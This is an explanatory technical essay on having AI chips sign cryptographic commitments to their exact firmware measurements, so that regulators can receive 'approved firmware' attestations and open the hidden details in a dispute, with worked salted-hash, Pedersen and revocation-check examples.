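# Sealed commitments to exact AI chip measurements that can be opened in a dispute

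## What chips report about themselves, and why exact values might be hidden

In attestation, a device sends a remote party a signed report on what hardware it is and what software it runs. Cloud customers already use it to check that a rented AI chip is genuine and runs its maker's firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device. Researchers in AI governance want to give similar reports to regulators and treaty inspectors. Sealed measurements are proposed for that second use. The chip would openly report that its firmware is on an approved list and attach a signed but locked record of exactly which firmware it was running. An authorized party could later have the record unlocked.

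The locked record is meant for disputes. Suppose a regulator has approved six firmware releases for the chips in a large data centre, and the company running the site sends in one report per chip per day. Every report has a valid signature and records only that the chip ran approved firmware. With 10,000 chips, the regulator holds 3.65 million reports after a year. Then a security researcher finds that one of the six releases has a flaw that lets a user switch off the chip's usage log. The regulator can't tell which chips ran that release, or in which weeks, because the reports don't distinguish one approved release from another. The company can consult its own records, but it is under suspicion, and nobody outside it has anything to check those records against.

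### What an Nvidia GPU reports today

More detailed reports would have settled the matter, and current AI chips produce them. The basic unit of these reports is a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single bit of the file changes the string.

The technique is older than AI chips. Poritz, Schunter and colleagues (2004), in *Property Attestation*, described how a PC does it with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small tamper-resistant security chip. The first block of startup code measures itself and then the next program, and each program measures its successor before handing over control. The TPM keeps the results in registers, and each new measurement changes a register by a fixed rule:

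new value = H(old value ‖ new measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value therefore depends on every component that the machine loaded and on the order in which it loaded them. Poritz and colleagues pointed out that malicious code can still run on such a machine; the scheme only guarantees that the TPM has a record of it.

Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI, has its own attestation process. Nvidia publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process by instrumenting Nvidia's driver and intercepting what passed between the driver and the chip. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. At startup, unchangeable code in the chip runs first, and the chip authenticates the next piece of firmware before starting it. The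 GPU then combines its secret key with measurements of that firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. A report is only as trustworthy as the parts of the chip that take the measurements and hold the signing key, which are called the root of trust.

The verifier, here a program running in the customer's protected virtual machine, first checks the attestation key that signed the report. It follows a chain of five certificates from that key up to Nvidia's root certificate and checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them. It also sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once, which the GPU includes in the signed report. A matching nonce shows that the report is not a replay of an earlier one.

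The report has 64 measurement records. Each one holds the hash of a component, a size field and a field specifying the kind of measurement. Another block of data identifies the driver and the vBIOS, the GPU's startup firmware. The verifier uses those identifiers to fetch two signed files from Nvidia, which list the measurements that known releases should produce, called reference values. It compares the records with these values, and a single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

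Nvidia's software condenses all this into a set of result fields, documented in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. One field records whether the comparison succeeded or failed. On its own, that would be close to the "approved firmware" of the example. But other fields give the exact driver version (550.90.07 in Nvidia's illustration), the exact vBIOS version and an identifier for the device. A regulator with a year of these results could easily sort the chips by release.

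A measurement identifies a piece of code but doesn't describe what the code does. Imamura (2026) observed in *Attestable Audit* that when the code is secret, a verifier can confirm only that "something with this digest is running" and must trust whoever supplied the reference value for the rest.

Physical access is a more awkward limit. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's threat model leaves out sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its wiring. A customer renting a GPU from a reputable cloud company might accept that risk, but in the oversight case the party with a motive to cheat has the chips in its own building. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted signing keys from current secure-computing platforms with equipment costing under a thousand dollars. Anyone who holds such a key can forge reports, and could forge the sealed measurements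 in them just as easily.

### Reasons to withhold the exact values

The classic case against exact reporting was made for PCs in 2004, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*. Sadeghi and Stüble feared that film distributors and large software companies would use attestation to shut out competitors. A content provider cannot evaluate every operating system at every patch level, so it will approve a few mainstream configurations and refuse users of Linux or OpenOffice, even if their machines are just as secure. Exact reports also give the recipient, and anyone who observes the exchange, a complete description of the machine, which saves an attacker the work of analysing it. Finally, each patch changes the measurements, so data locked to the old configuration becomes unreadable after an update, although the machine may be safer than before.

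Poritz and colleagues, working at IBM in the same year, reached much the same list. They made one exception for company networks where all machines share a few stable configurations, saying that exact reporting there can be practical and efficient and may raise no privacy problem. A hall of identical GPUs running a handful of firmware releases looks a lot like such a network. The difficulty of keeping up with countless configurations, a major concern for home PCs, is therefore a weak argument for hiding anything about AI chips.

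The security argument for hiding exact values has held up better. In *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, a draft for the body that writes the internet's technical standards, Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann (2026) explain that an attacker can use a list of firmware versions to work out which known vulnerabilities to try. Even a boot counter can help, since an increase may confirm that an attack has worked. A regulator's archive of exact measurements is one more place such a list could leak from, which matters to an AI company whose model weights are a target for theft.

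Exact measurements of an AI cluster could also expose engineering choices, such as custom firmware or unusual settings, that the company would rather keep from rivals. George (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Remote Attestation Protocol*, raised a similar objection to ordinary measurement logs, which show one supplier the software of all the others on the same machine.

Ounsworth and colleagues warn that data identifying a device's make can enable discrimination between vendors, leading to vendor lock-in or forced obsolescence. They accept its use inside a managed environment such as a data centre, where one administration is in charge. Oversight by an outside government does not fit that description very well, especially if the government also favours a domestic chipmaker.

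Sadeghi and Stüble's solution was to report what a platform guarantees but not how it does so. A trusted third party evaluates a configuration and certifies that it has some property, such as keeping processes strictly separate. The machine then proves that it has the property, and the recipient should learn nothing else about its configuration. This kind of attestation is a property report.

Debes (2022), in *Convincing Without Revealing*, built a version that uses a TPM. A manager approves a configuration and ties a signing key in the device to it, so the key works only while the device is in the approved state. The verifier sends a nonce and gets back a signature. A valid signature shows that the configuration was approved without revealing any details of the platform.

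The literature uses the term loosely. In the property attestation that *PAL*M* (2026) describes for large generative models, the verifier receives the measurement, and a trusted authority provides the reference values that correspond to the property. Below, a property report always withholds the measurements.

Such a report omits the release and the settings. It also hides changes, because a chip that moves from one approved release to another and back again produces identical reports throughout. The most serious problem for the regulator in the example is that the report includes only the verdict, without the measurements behind it. The flawed release was on the approved list when the reports came in, so all of them were correct at the time. With the measurements, the regulator could check last year's data against a corrected list.

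### Commitments

A commitment can preserve evidence without revealing it. When a house is sold by sealed bids, each buyer gives the agent a written offer in a closed envelope. The agent cannot read the offer before the deadline, and the buyer cannot change it after hearing what others have bid. A cryptographic commitment works like the sealed envelope. It is a short value computed from the message and a secret random number called the opening value.

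Cryptographers require a commitment to be hiding, meaning that it does not reveal the message, and binding, meaning that the person who made it cannot later open it to a different message. To open it, that person reveals the message and the opening value together, so that anyone can repeat the computation and check whether the result matches the commitment.

The random number is there because firmware is easy to guess. If the chip published a plain hash of its measurement, the regulator could hash the measurements of the six approved releases and see which one matches. George describes this attack on ordinary measurement logs, where a curious verifier builds a reverse lookup table from hashes to programs. Imamura likewise says that plain hashes conceal only material that is too unpredictable to guess.

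Unlike a sealed envelope, which an estate agent can tear open under a court order, a well-made commitment can't be opened without its opening value. If that value is lost, the court can't see the measurement either.

A chip publishes a sealed measurement only as a signed commitment. (TPM manuals use "sealing" to mean locking data to a configuration, which Sadeghi and Stüble complained about.) In the data centre example, each daily report would contain the words "approved firmware" and a commitment to the exact measurements. The root of trust would have to compute that commitment itself, since software under the company's control could commit to the measurements of any release.

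The company in the example is the operator, the party that owns or runs the chips under oversight. The vendor designs the chips, signs their firmware and normally publishes the reference values. When the flaw is discovered, an arbiter decides whether the sealed measurements for the period must be opened. An inspector receives the opened values, checks them against the commitments and looks for the flawed release among them. The arbiter might be a court and the inspector a technical agency, or one regulator might do both jobs.

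A state may not trust reference values from a chip designer in a rival state's territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the two states could produce the values jointly by emulating a compliant startup process on hardware that keeps the operator's code confidential.

### How far the idea has come

Nobody appears to have built or even specified an AI chip that combines a property report with a sealed measurement and a procedure for opening it. The combination is a proposal, and its parts are at very different stages of development.

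Signed measurements are the most mature part. Nvidia ships them, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for them on the accelerators in the enclaves that hold model weights. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment*, a draft by Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati (2026), would give GPUs and other devices a common format for reporting identity, firmware state and configuration. On AMD's server processors, according to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the signature also covers data that the customer's virtual machine chooses to commit to when it requests the report. A signed report can therefore carry a commitment, but here software in the virtual machine supplies it, and a sealed measurement needs the root of trust to do so.

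*SD-CWT* (2025), an IETF draft, defines a token format for revealing chosen facts later. An issuer signs salted hashes of several claims, each made with a random value mixed in, and the holder discloses only the claims it selects. The privacy framework by Ounsworth and colleagues recommends considering this format, and mentions proofs that a component belongs to an approved set without showing which member it is. But it applies both techniques to the result that a verifier passes on, so the verifier still sees the chip's detailed evidence and becomes another party holding the secret. The framework is also at an early stage. Ounsworth and colleagues called it "a rough -00" when they submitted it for adoption by an IETF working group.

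George's thesis describes the closest thing to a working sealed measurement, which runs on an ordinary computer with a TPM. The machine blinds every entry in its measurement log, and the TPM signs a value that depends on all of them. The machine can then reveal selected entries to a verifier and prove that they match the blinded ones, while the rest stay hidden. In one of George's use cases, the International Atomic Energy Agency could check the software of its surveillance cameras at a nuclear power plant without learning anything about the plant's other programs.

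In *Remote Attestation with Constrained Disclosure*, George, Eckel and colleagues (2023) tested a prototype on Raspberry Pi computers. Verification took about 180 milliseconds longer than with ordinary attestation, a trivial delay for a daily report. However, the design is for routine checks, in which each verifier sees its own pre-agreed share of the entries every time. It has no arbiter and gives no assurance about the entries that stay blinded. Privacy also depends on the verifiers not sharing their entries with each other.

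AI governance research has so far produced more plans for hardware than actual hardware. Ansari (2026) rated 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and listed privacy-preserving verification as one of those that do not yet exist at the grade governance would need. Ansari estimates that the on-chip mechanisms treaties need most will take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it will take 4 more years before enough chips in use have them.

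Sealed measurements might avoid part of that wait, because they only add a computation to a report that chips already make. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends building on existing attestation features and studying whether firmware updates could turn processors already inside AI accelerators into trusted monitors. If this works, chips already in data centres could seal their measurements without new silicon.

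## How a chip seals its exact measurements

In a sealed report, the root of trust would sign a commitment to the measurements instead of the measurements themselves. *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (Chen, Löhr and colleagues, 2008) describes a protocol for TPMs that has nearly all the steps. The TPM signs a commitment to the machine's configuration, and a verifier can check, without seeing the configuration, that a genuine TPM recorded it.

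For a GPU under oversight, the procedure might run like this:

1. The root of trust measures the firmware and settings at startup, as it does today. Call the result m.
2. The regulator sends a nonce, N.
3. The root of trust draws a random number, r, which is the opening value.
4. It computes the commitment, C, from m and r.
5. It looks for m on the list of approved releases and turns the result into a property claim.
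6. It signs N, the claim and C together, and sends all three to the regulator with the signature.

The regulator receives neither m nor r, so someone has to keep both in case of a dispute. The chip has to sign the whole message with one signature. If it signed the claim and the commitment separately, the operator could pair today's claim with a commitment from another chip or another day.

Chen and colleagues considered having the TPM compare its configuration with each entry on the list and sign the result, a 1 or a 0, together with the nonce and the list. They decided against this because a TPM has very little memory and the list might be long. In their protocol, the TPM signs only the commitment and the nonce. It then gives the opening value to the host computer, which attaches a proof that the hidden configuration is on the list. A list of six approved releases is short enough that a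 GPU's root of trust could probably do the comparison itself.

### Salted hashes

The simplest commitment is a hash of the measurement and the opening value together:

C = H(m, r)

Cryptographers call r a salt when they use it this way. The salt has to be long enough that nobody can try every value. *Selective Disclosure CBOR Web Tokens (SD-CWT)* (Prorock, Steele and colleagues, 2026) requires at least 128 random bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

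The encoding also has to make clear where the measurement m ends and the salt r begins. If the chip just joined two variable-length strings, the operator could later move the boundary and pass off part of the salt as part of the measurement.

Neither hiding nor binding is unconditional here. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every 128-bit salt with each of the six approved releases, and would almost certainly find that only one combination matches the commitment, which would reveal the release. A hash function such as SHA-256 has more possible inputs than 256-bit outputs, so some different inputs must have the same hash. The commitment is binding only because nobody knows a practical way to find them.

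### Pedersen commitments

Chen and colleagues used a commitment that the cryptographer Torben Pedersen had devised:

C = g^m h^r mod P

P is a large prime, and "mod P" means keeping the remainder after division by P. The public numbers g and h are chosen so that the powers of each run through the same Q values before repeating, where Q is another large prime, called the order. Both m and r are whole numbers smaller than Q. A measurement too long to fit, such as the 384-bit hashes in Nvidia's GPU reports, would first have to be hashed to a shorter value.

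Tiny numbers show how it works. Take P = 23, h = 2 and g = 8. The powers of 2 leave the remainders 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, and then start again, so the order is 11. Suppose the approved releases have the measurements 1 to 6, the chip is running release 5, and it draws r = 4. Then:

- 8⁵ = 32,768, which leaves 16
- 2⁴ = 16
- 16 × 16 = 256, which leaves 3

The chip publishes C = 3. But every other release also has an opening value that gives 3:

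| Release (m) | Opening value (r) | g^m h^r mod 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 |

The chip picks r at random, so every row is equally likely, and an observer who sees the 3 can't tell which row the chip used. This is also true with full-sized numbers, even if the observer has unlimited computing power, so a Pedersen commitment is unconditionally hiding.

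The same table shows why binding fails if a dishonest operator knows how g and h are related. Suppose the chip was running release 5 and the operator wants to open C = 3 as release 2. It needs an opening value r that works with m = 2. Because g = h³, C equals h raised to the power 3m + r. The chip's values, m = 5 and r = 4, give 3 × 5 + 4 = 19, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by the order, 11. The operator gets the same remainder by choosing r = 2, since 3 × 2 + 2 = 8. The inspector computes 8² × 2² = 256, divides by 23, gets a remainder of 3 and accepts the false opening.

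In the example, anyone can find the exponent 3 by trial and error. With numbers hundreds of digits long, finding it is the discrete logarithm problem, which no ordinary computer can solve in practice, although a large quantum computer could. Binding is exactly as strong as this problem is hard. Anyone who produced two openings of one commitment, (m, r) and (m′, r′), could compute the secret exponent as (r′ − r)/(m − m′), dividing modulo the order. For the two openings above, this is (2 − 4)/(5 − 2), or 3. Chen and colleagues used the same calculation in their security proof.

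Anyone who chooses g by raising h to a secret power can therefore supply false openings for every chip that uses it. Chen and colleagues require only that the exponent be kept from the host computer. Under a treaty, an inspecting state would also worry that a chip vendor might side with the operator. A safer method is to compute g from a public text by a fixed rule, so that nobody knows the exponent.

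No commitment can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding. If C fits every possible measurement, then false openings exist, and the inspector is protected only by the difficulty of finding them. A Pedersen commitment is unconditionally hiding, so the operator's measurement stays secret however fast computers become. A salted hash is simpler for a routine daily report, and the main reason to choose Pedersen is that the operator can more easily prove things about a measurement without revealing it.

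Neither construction needs much from the hardware. Chen and colleagues wrote that the TPMs of the time could already generate random numbers, compute the necessary powers and sign the result. Those TPMs lacked a command to sign a commitment to a stored configuration, because the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that specifies TPMs, had not defined one. Adding it would take "only firmware changes". The TPM would generate one more random number and do one more calculation than for an ordinary report, but still sign only once. Its work would not increase with the number of approved configurations.

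The estimate applies to TPMs, and a GPU maker would have to confirm that its own root of trust has a sound source of random numbers. A salted hash requires even less from the chip than a Pedersen commitment does, since any chip that measures its firmware can already compute hashes.

### Guessing the firmware

An unsalted hash is easy to look up because vendors publish the reference values. Nvidia runs a public service for them, and an April 2025 example on the IETF wiki shows how to use it with two requests. The first returns the identifiers of all available files, which cover GPU drivers, vBIOS releases, network cards and switches. The second uses one of those identifiers to get the reference values for that release. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives the commands for an H100 driver and vBIOS, which require a key from an Nvidia developer account.

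The identifiers contain the product and version, as in NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, so an observer who matched an unsalted hash to one of the files would know the exact release. Hashing the driver and vBIOS measurements together would not help much. Even a thousand drivers and a thousand vBIOS releases, probably far more than Nvidia offers for any one product, make only a million combinations, which a laptop could hash in seconds.

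NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the measurements that the ConnectX-8 network card reports. One is a hash of the individual card's hardware configuration, and NVIDIA leaves this hash out of the published reference file. If the card hashed that value together with its firmware measurements, the value might act as an unintended salt, but a poor one, because anyone who had ever seen a full report from the card would know it.

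Sealing only the firmware hashes in the ConnectX-8 list would not hide the firmware. The card also reports its firmware version numbers in plain form, and two further entries are firmware identifiers that should match values in the card's own certificates. The recipient could therefore still identify the firmware if a designer left the version fields in the report or sent the usual certificates with it.

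A narrow property claim can do the same, even with a good salt. The regulator in the data centre example knows that the firmware is one of six releases, so a blind guess is right one time in six. Chen and colleagues included this limit in their definition of privacy, which measures only how much better an attacker does than a random guess among the n configurations on the list. A scheme with only two configurations on its list can meet the definition perfectly, even though a random guess is right half the time. In practice, a regulator could often do better than a blind guess by looking at release dates, since most operators install updates within a few months.

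Repeated questions narrow down the possible releases further. Suppose a chip reports on Monday that its firmware has the new usage log, which is true of releases 3 to 6, and on Tuesday that it supports an older network card, which is true of releases 1 to 3. If nobody updated the chip in between, it must be running release 3. Chen and colleagues warned about this attack and advised the machine's owner to refuse lists that are too short and to limit repeated questions.

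An operator under inspection may not be free to refuse such a question, and a regulator could even ask one by accident. For example, if the regulator removes release 4 from the approved list, the next day's failed checks will show which chips are running release 4. An oversight agreement would therefore need to fix in advance which properties the chips report and how the approved list changes.

### One commitment or many

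A GPU report has 64 measurement records. A chip could join them into one short, simple commitment, but opening it would expose all 64. An inspector looking for a flawed firmware release would also see any custom settings.

The ConnectX-8 list illustrates what separate commitments could protect. The card reports eight long hashes, of which two identify firmware, four identify firmware settings (two set by the server maker and two by Nvidia), and two identify hardware. A dispute over a firmware flaw would probably require opening only the two firmware hashes, so the server maker's settings could stay sealed.

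Separate commitments take more space, though not enough to matter for a daily report. With SHA-256, 64 of them take about 2 kilobytes. The 3.65 million reports a year in the example would take roughly 7.5 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. If the chips reported every minute, the archive would grow by about 11 terabytes a year, and a more compact method would be worth using.

A hash tree is one such method. It combines many commitments into a single short value but still allows the operator to open them one at a time. Take four measurements, m₁ to m₄, for the boot firmware, the vBIOS, the driver and the settings. The chip first makes a salted hash of each one:

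L₁ = H(m₁, r₁), L₂ = H(m₂, r₂), L₃ = H(m₃, r₃), L₄ = H(m₄, r₄)

It then hashes these in pairs, and hashes the results together:

A = H(L₁, L₂), B = H(L₃, L₄), root = H(A, B)

The chip signs only the root. To open the vBIOS measurement alone, the operator reveals m₂ and r₂, along with the helper hashes L₁ and B. The inspector computes L₂ from m₂ and r₂, then A from L₁ and L₂, then the root from A and B, and compares the result with the signed root. A tree over 64 records works the same way, with six helper hashes for each opening. If the chips reported every minute, the roots would take up about 170 gigabytes a year.

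Each measurement needs its own salt. When the operator opens the vBIOS measurement, the inspector also sees L₁. If L₁ were an unsalted hash, the inspector could identify the boot firmware using the published reference values. The order of the measurements also has to be fixed, or the operator could open the driver's measurement and present it as the vBIOS measurement.

### A possible standard format

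The draft by Prorock and colleagues provides a ready-made format for separate salted hashes. It extends the CBOR Web Token, a compact signed message that the IETF designed with small devices in mind. Its running example is an inspection certificate that shows the item passed but hides the inspector's licence number.

To hide the number, the issuer of the certificate puts a 128-bit salt, the number and the field's label into an array and hashes the array, using SHA-256 unless the issuer specifies another function. The issuer puts the hash into the token in place of the number and signs the token. The holder receives all the salts and hidden values. The verifier hashes each value the holder reveals, with its salt and label, and looks for the same hash in the signed token. If a revealed value matches no hash, the token is invalid.

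A chip could use the same layout, with "approved firmware" in place of the passed inspection and a measurement in place of the licence number. The root of trust would act as issuer, the operator as holder and the regulator as verifier.

The format isn't a perfect fit for chip measurements. Prorock and colleagues compare the issuer to an outside party that vouches for a device, such as its manufacturer, so a chip sealing its own measurements would be a new use. Their format also puts the verifier's nonce in an outer token that the holder signs. Here the holder is the operator, who is under suspicion, so the nonce would have to go in the part that the chip signs. Otherwise the operator could wrap an old sealed report in a new outer token.

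Hidden claims can contain further hidden claims, so a chip could hide its whole configuration as one item and each setting separately inside it. This resembles a hash tree, except that to reveal an inner value, the holder must also reveal every layer that encloses it, including any fields those layers don't hide separately. The issuer can also add decoys, which are salted hashes that don't correspond to any value, so that the number of hashes doesn't show how many components or settings a device has.

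The draft also allows encrypted disclosures. The holder can encrypt a salt and its value for a specific recipient and attach the result to the token. The party that first receives the token checks the signatures and forwards the encrypted part to that recipient, who decrypts it, hashes the salt and value, and compares the hash with the one in the token. A regulator could therefore store encrypted openings that only an arbiter can read.

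But the regulator couldn't check them, so an operator could encrypt the wrong salt, or gibberish, and nobody would find out until the arbiter tried to use it. The two sides also have to share a secret key beforehand, and Prorock and colleagues leave key management to whoever adapts the format for a particular use.

The format is not yet a standard. In spring 2026, the IETF's *Secure Patterns for Internet CrEdentials (spice)* showed that version 07 of the draft had not yet gone from its working group to the committee that approves standards. Version 08 appeared on 1 June 2026 and was due to lapse on 3 December, because IETF drafts expire after six months unless updated or replaced. Prorock and colleagues list three open-source implementations, all prototypes, and nobody has tested whether they work with one another.

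### Where the randomness comes from

A chip that draws a new random value r for every report produces commitments that look unrelated, even if its firmware never changes. The regulator still knows which chip sent each report but can't tell whether the chip's firmware changed between Monday and Tuesday. If the chip used the same r every day, identical firmware would give an identical commitment, so the regulator would notice any change. If all 10,000 chips shared one r, the regulator could also group them by firmware release, without knowing which release each group was running.

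A regulator might want that information, but reusing r is a risky way to provide it. Once the operator opens one report, the inspector knows r and can work out which release every other report made with it hides by testing the six approved releases. Prorock and colleagues require an independent salt for each hidden value for much the same reason.

With Pedersen commitments, trouble starts even before the first opening. If a chip moves from measurement m₁ to m₂ and keeps the same r, an observer can divide one commitment by the other and r cancels out:

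C₁ / C₂ = g^(m₁ − m₂) mod P

There are only 30 ways to move from one of six releases to another. The observer computes the right-hand side for each, finds the one that fits, and learns both the old release and the new one. Fresh randomness is the better choice. If an oversight agreement calls for changes to be visible, the chip can openly report a signed statement that its measurements differ from those in the last report.

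Even then, other parts of the report may reveal changes. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's attestation key depends partly on its early firmware, so an update to that firmware produces a new key. Reinstalling the old release should restore the old key, so a regulator could follow the changes by watching the keys. Deriving the key this way stops altered firmware from signing with the genuine version's key. A designer who wanted to hide updates would need a key that stays the same across approved releases and another way to protect it from bad firmware.

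Operators have their own reason to worry about r, because the chip could use it to secretly send out data. A number that looks random may be an encrypted message to someone who holds the key. Prorock and colleagues warn that an issuer could communicate secretly with a verifier this way, or through the order of the fields or the precision of the timestamps. In a sealed report, r stays hidden until an opening, but a dishonest chip could still send data through the commitment C by drawing new values of r until the first bits of C matched the message.

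To send 16 bits, the chip would need about 65,000 attempts, which it could make quickly because it computes hashes. Together, the 10,000 chips could leak about 20 kilobytes a day, which is far too little for the weights of a large model but more than enough for an encryption key. An operator using chips from a rival country might worry about such a leak.

A simple defence is for the operator to supply the random number r. This does not help the operator cheat, because binding has to hold even when the committer picks r. An operator that picks an easily guessed number harms only its own secrecy. The chip would still have to measure the firmware and compute the commitment itself. Letting the operator supply r would depart from the SD-CWT rule that the issuer generates the salts.

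Alternatively, the chip could derive each r from a secret seed and a counter by a published rule. An operator that also held the seed could recompute every r and check that the chip had followed the rule. Neither method covers the signature, which in many schemes uses its own random number. A careful design would therefore also use a signature scheme that needs no fresh randomness and a fixed encoding for the rest of the report.

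## Checking facts about a sealed measurement without opening it

The single signature on a sealed report shows that the property claim and the commitment C came from the same chip at the same time, but not that the claim is about m, the measurement inside C. Suppose the root of trust seals the measurement of the firmware it actually started, but copies the property claim from driver software that the operator controls. The operator could run unapproved firmware for a year, and every report would have a valid signature, a correct commitment and a false claim. The regulator would find out only if someone opened a commitment.

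A verifier that sees only the commitment C needs assurance that the claim and C concern the same firmware. This problem does not arise in schemes such as *PAL*M*, where the verifier receives the measurement.

### Two ways to link the claim to the commitment

The root of trust can check m against the approved list, or the operator's host computer can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a design for showing that a virtual machine runs in a genuine cloud data centre, has the same two options. Its certificates can reveal the customer's cloud region, so the protected virtual machine could check them internally and release a one-bit result, or prove in zero knowledge that they belong to an approved provider.

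For a list of six releases, the comparison inside the chip is much simpler. But the chip can run only the checks that its designers and the regulator had thought of when it made the report. If someone discovers a flaw a year later, the chip has probably discarded the old measurement. The host can still prove new facts about old reports, because it needs only C, m and the opening value r to make a proof.

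*A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) shows how such a proof works with a TPM. It relies on the kind of certifier that Sadeghi and Stüble had proposed. Each certificate names the configuration it covers, so the host can't simply show it to the verifier. Instead, the two sides do the following:

1. The TPM signs C and the verifier's nonce, and gives the host C, r and the signature.
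2. The host takes the certificate for its configuration and disguises it with a random number, so that nobody can recognise it from one report to the next.
3. The host proves that it knows a measurement that is both inside C and in a valid certificate for the property.
4. The verifier checks the TPM's signature on C and then the proof.

The third step checks that the commitment and the certificate contain the same measurement, m. The host picks a random mask k and sends s = k + c·m. The host cannot choose c freely because it is a hash of the values in the exchange. The verifier puts the same s into two equations, one for the commitment and one for the certificate. If the commitment and certificate contained different measurements, the host would have a negligible chance of making both equations balance. The mask keeps the verifier from working out m from s.

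The 2008 protocol by Chen and colleagues needs no certificates. Instead, the two sides agree on a list of acceptable configurations, and the host divides C by g^m for each one. For the true configuration the result is h^r, and the host knows r. The host then makes a ring signature, which shows that it knows the exponent for one of the results without revealing which one.

Both protocols need a Pedersen commitment. A salted hash lacks the algebraic structure they use, so the host would need a slower, general-purpose proof system. In *PIRANHAS* (Hofmann, Lehwalder and colleagues, 2026), a device proves that a set signed by its manufacturer contains a commitment to the device's attestation response. A laptop made the proof in 305 milliseconds, and checking it took 30 milliseconds. The scheme also hides which device is reporting, and a regulator would not want that. If a proof about a salted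 firmware hash took about as long, one laptop could make proofs for the 3.65 million reports in the data centre example in 13 days.

### Asking whether a chip ran flawed firmware

A certificate is unreliable if the examination behind it missed a weakness. Chen and colleagues noted in 2006 that certifiers are normally liable for deliberate misconduct but not for such oversights. They therefore added a revocation check, in which the host shows whether the configuration inside C is on a list of bad ones. The check builds on a method for proving whether two hidden exponents are equal, from Camenisch and Shoup's *Practical Verifiable Encryption and Decryption of Discrete Logarithms* (2002).

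The check uses the public numbers P, g and h of the Pedersen commitment and a third one, f. For a flawed release with measurement b, it goes like this:

1. Both sides compute G = C / g^b mod P. If the chip was running the flawed release, G is exactly h^r.
2. The operator sends F = f^r mod P, which ties it to one value of r.
3. The operator draws a random number β and sends D = (h^r / G)^β mod P.
4. It proves in zero knowledge that it used the same r throughout and computed D correctly.
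5. The regulator checks the proof and looks at D. If D is 1, the chip was running the flawed release. If D is anything else, it was not.

The operator can't just send h^r, because the regulator could divide C by it to get g^m and see which of the six releases it matches. Raising the result to the power β prevents this.

The small numbers from the Pedersen example, P = 23, g = 8 and h = 2, illustrate both outcomes. The chip was running release 5 with r = 4, so C = 3 and h^r = 16. Let β be 3.

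| Flawed release (b) | G | h^r / G | D | Was the chip running it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 18 | No |
| 5 | 16 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

An operator whose chip ran the flawed release can't avoid the 1, since 1 raised to any power is 1. When the answer is no, D is equally likely to be any of the other possible values, no matter which other release the chip was running. The regulator therefore learns nothing more from the 18 in the table.

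In the data centre dispute, the regulator would name the hash of the release that let users switch off the usage log. The operator would look up m and r for each report in the archive and return a proof. The regulator would then know which chips had the flaw and on which days. For every other report, it would know only that the chip was running one of the other five releases. If the result for a chip changed from yes to no in May, the regulator could tell when the operator replaced the flawed firmware, but not which release replaced it.

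The check weakens the commitment. F depends only on r, so anyone who can solve the discrete logarithm problem can work out r and then m. With f = 3 in the small example, F is 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12. Trying successive powers of 3 quickly gives r = 4, and only release 5 fits that value. Even a quantum computer could not find the secret in an unused Pedersen commitment, but once the operator has answered a question about it, the secret is safe only until someone builds a large enough quantum computer. Anyone who knows which power of f gives h can also compute h^r directly from F, so f, like g, should be derived from a public text by a fixed rule.

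A list with several entries leaks information more immediately, because the 2006 protocol uses the same β for all of them. Suppose releases 2 and 3 are both flawed. A chip running release 5 answers D₂ = 18 and D₃ = 16, and neither is 1. Dividing 16 by 18 gives 6 (since 6 × 18 = 108, which leaves 16), and this is g^β. The regulator can then compute the D₃ that each release m would have produced, which is (g^β)^(3 − m). Only release 5 gives 16. Real measurements differ by more than 1, which adds one easy step to the calculation.

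The remedy is to use a new β for each entry. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007) does this in a similar check, where a device draws a separate random number for each entry on a revocation list. The scheme, developed at Intel, lets the device prove that it holds a genuine, unrevoked key without revealing which key it is.

### What the check can't find, and what it gives away

The regulator must already know the hash of the bad firmware. If nobody knows whether the firmware caused an incident at a data centre, the regulator has no hash to put on the list. An investigator who wants to compare every setting on the affected chips with those on the unaffected ones needs the measurements themselves.

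Even a known flaw can be hard to list if the chip seals everything in one commitment, as the TPM in the 2006 protocol does with its whole configuration. If a GPU did the same with its 64 measurement records, a flawed driver would have no hash of its own. The regulator would have to list every combination of that driver with a vBIOS and a set of settings, including settings it had never seen. If the chip committed to each component separately, the regulator would need only one entry for the driver.

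The operator also has to cooperate, and must have kept m and r for every report. In the scheme by Brickell and Li, a device that sees it is on the revocation list can stop before answering, and the verifier can't tell whether it was revoked or never belonged to the group. A data centre operator's refusal is easier to trace, because the regulator knows which chip signed each commitment. If valid proofs arrive for 9,400 out of 10,000 chips, the other 600 are under suspicion. An oversight agreement could treat a missing proof as a yes, or as grounds for demanding full disclosure. Either rule would also apply to an honest operator that had lost m or r.

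Repeated questions narrow down the release here too. Three yes-or-no questions are always enough to identify one of six releases if each covers about half of those still possible. The 2006 check is less private, because each entry on the list gets its own D and a yes shows which entry matched. A regulator that put all six approved releases on the list would learn every chip's firmware in one round.

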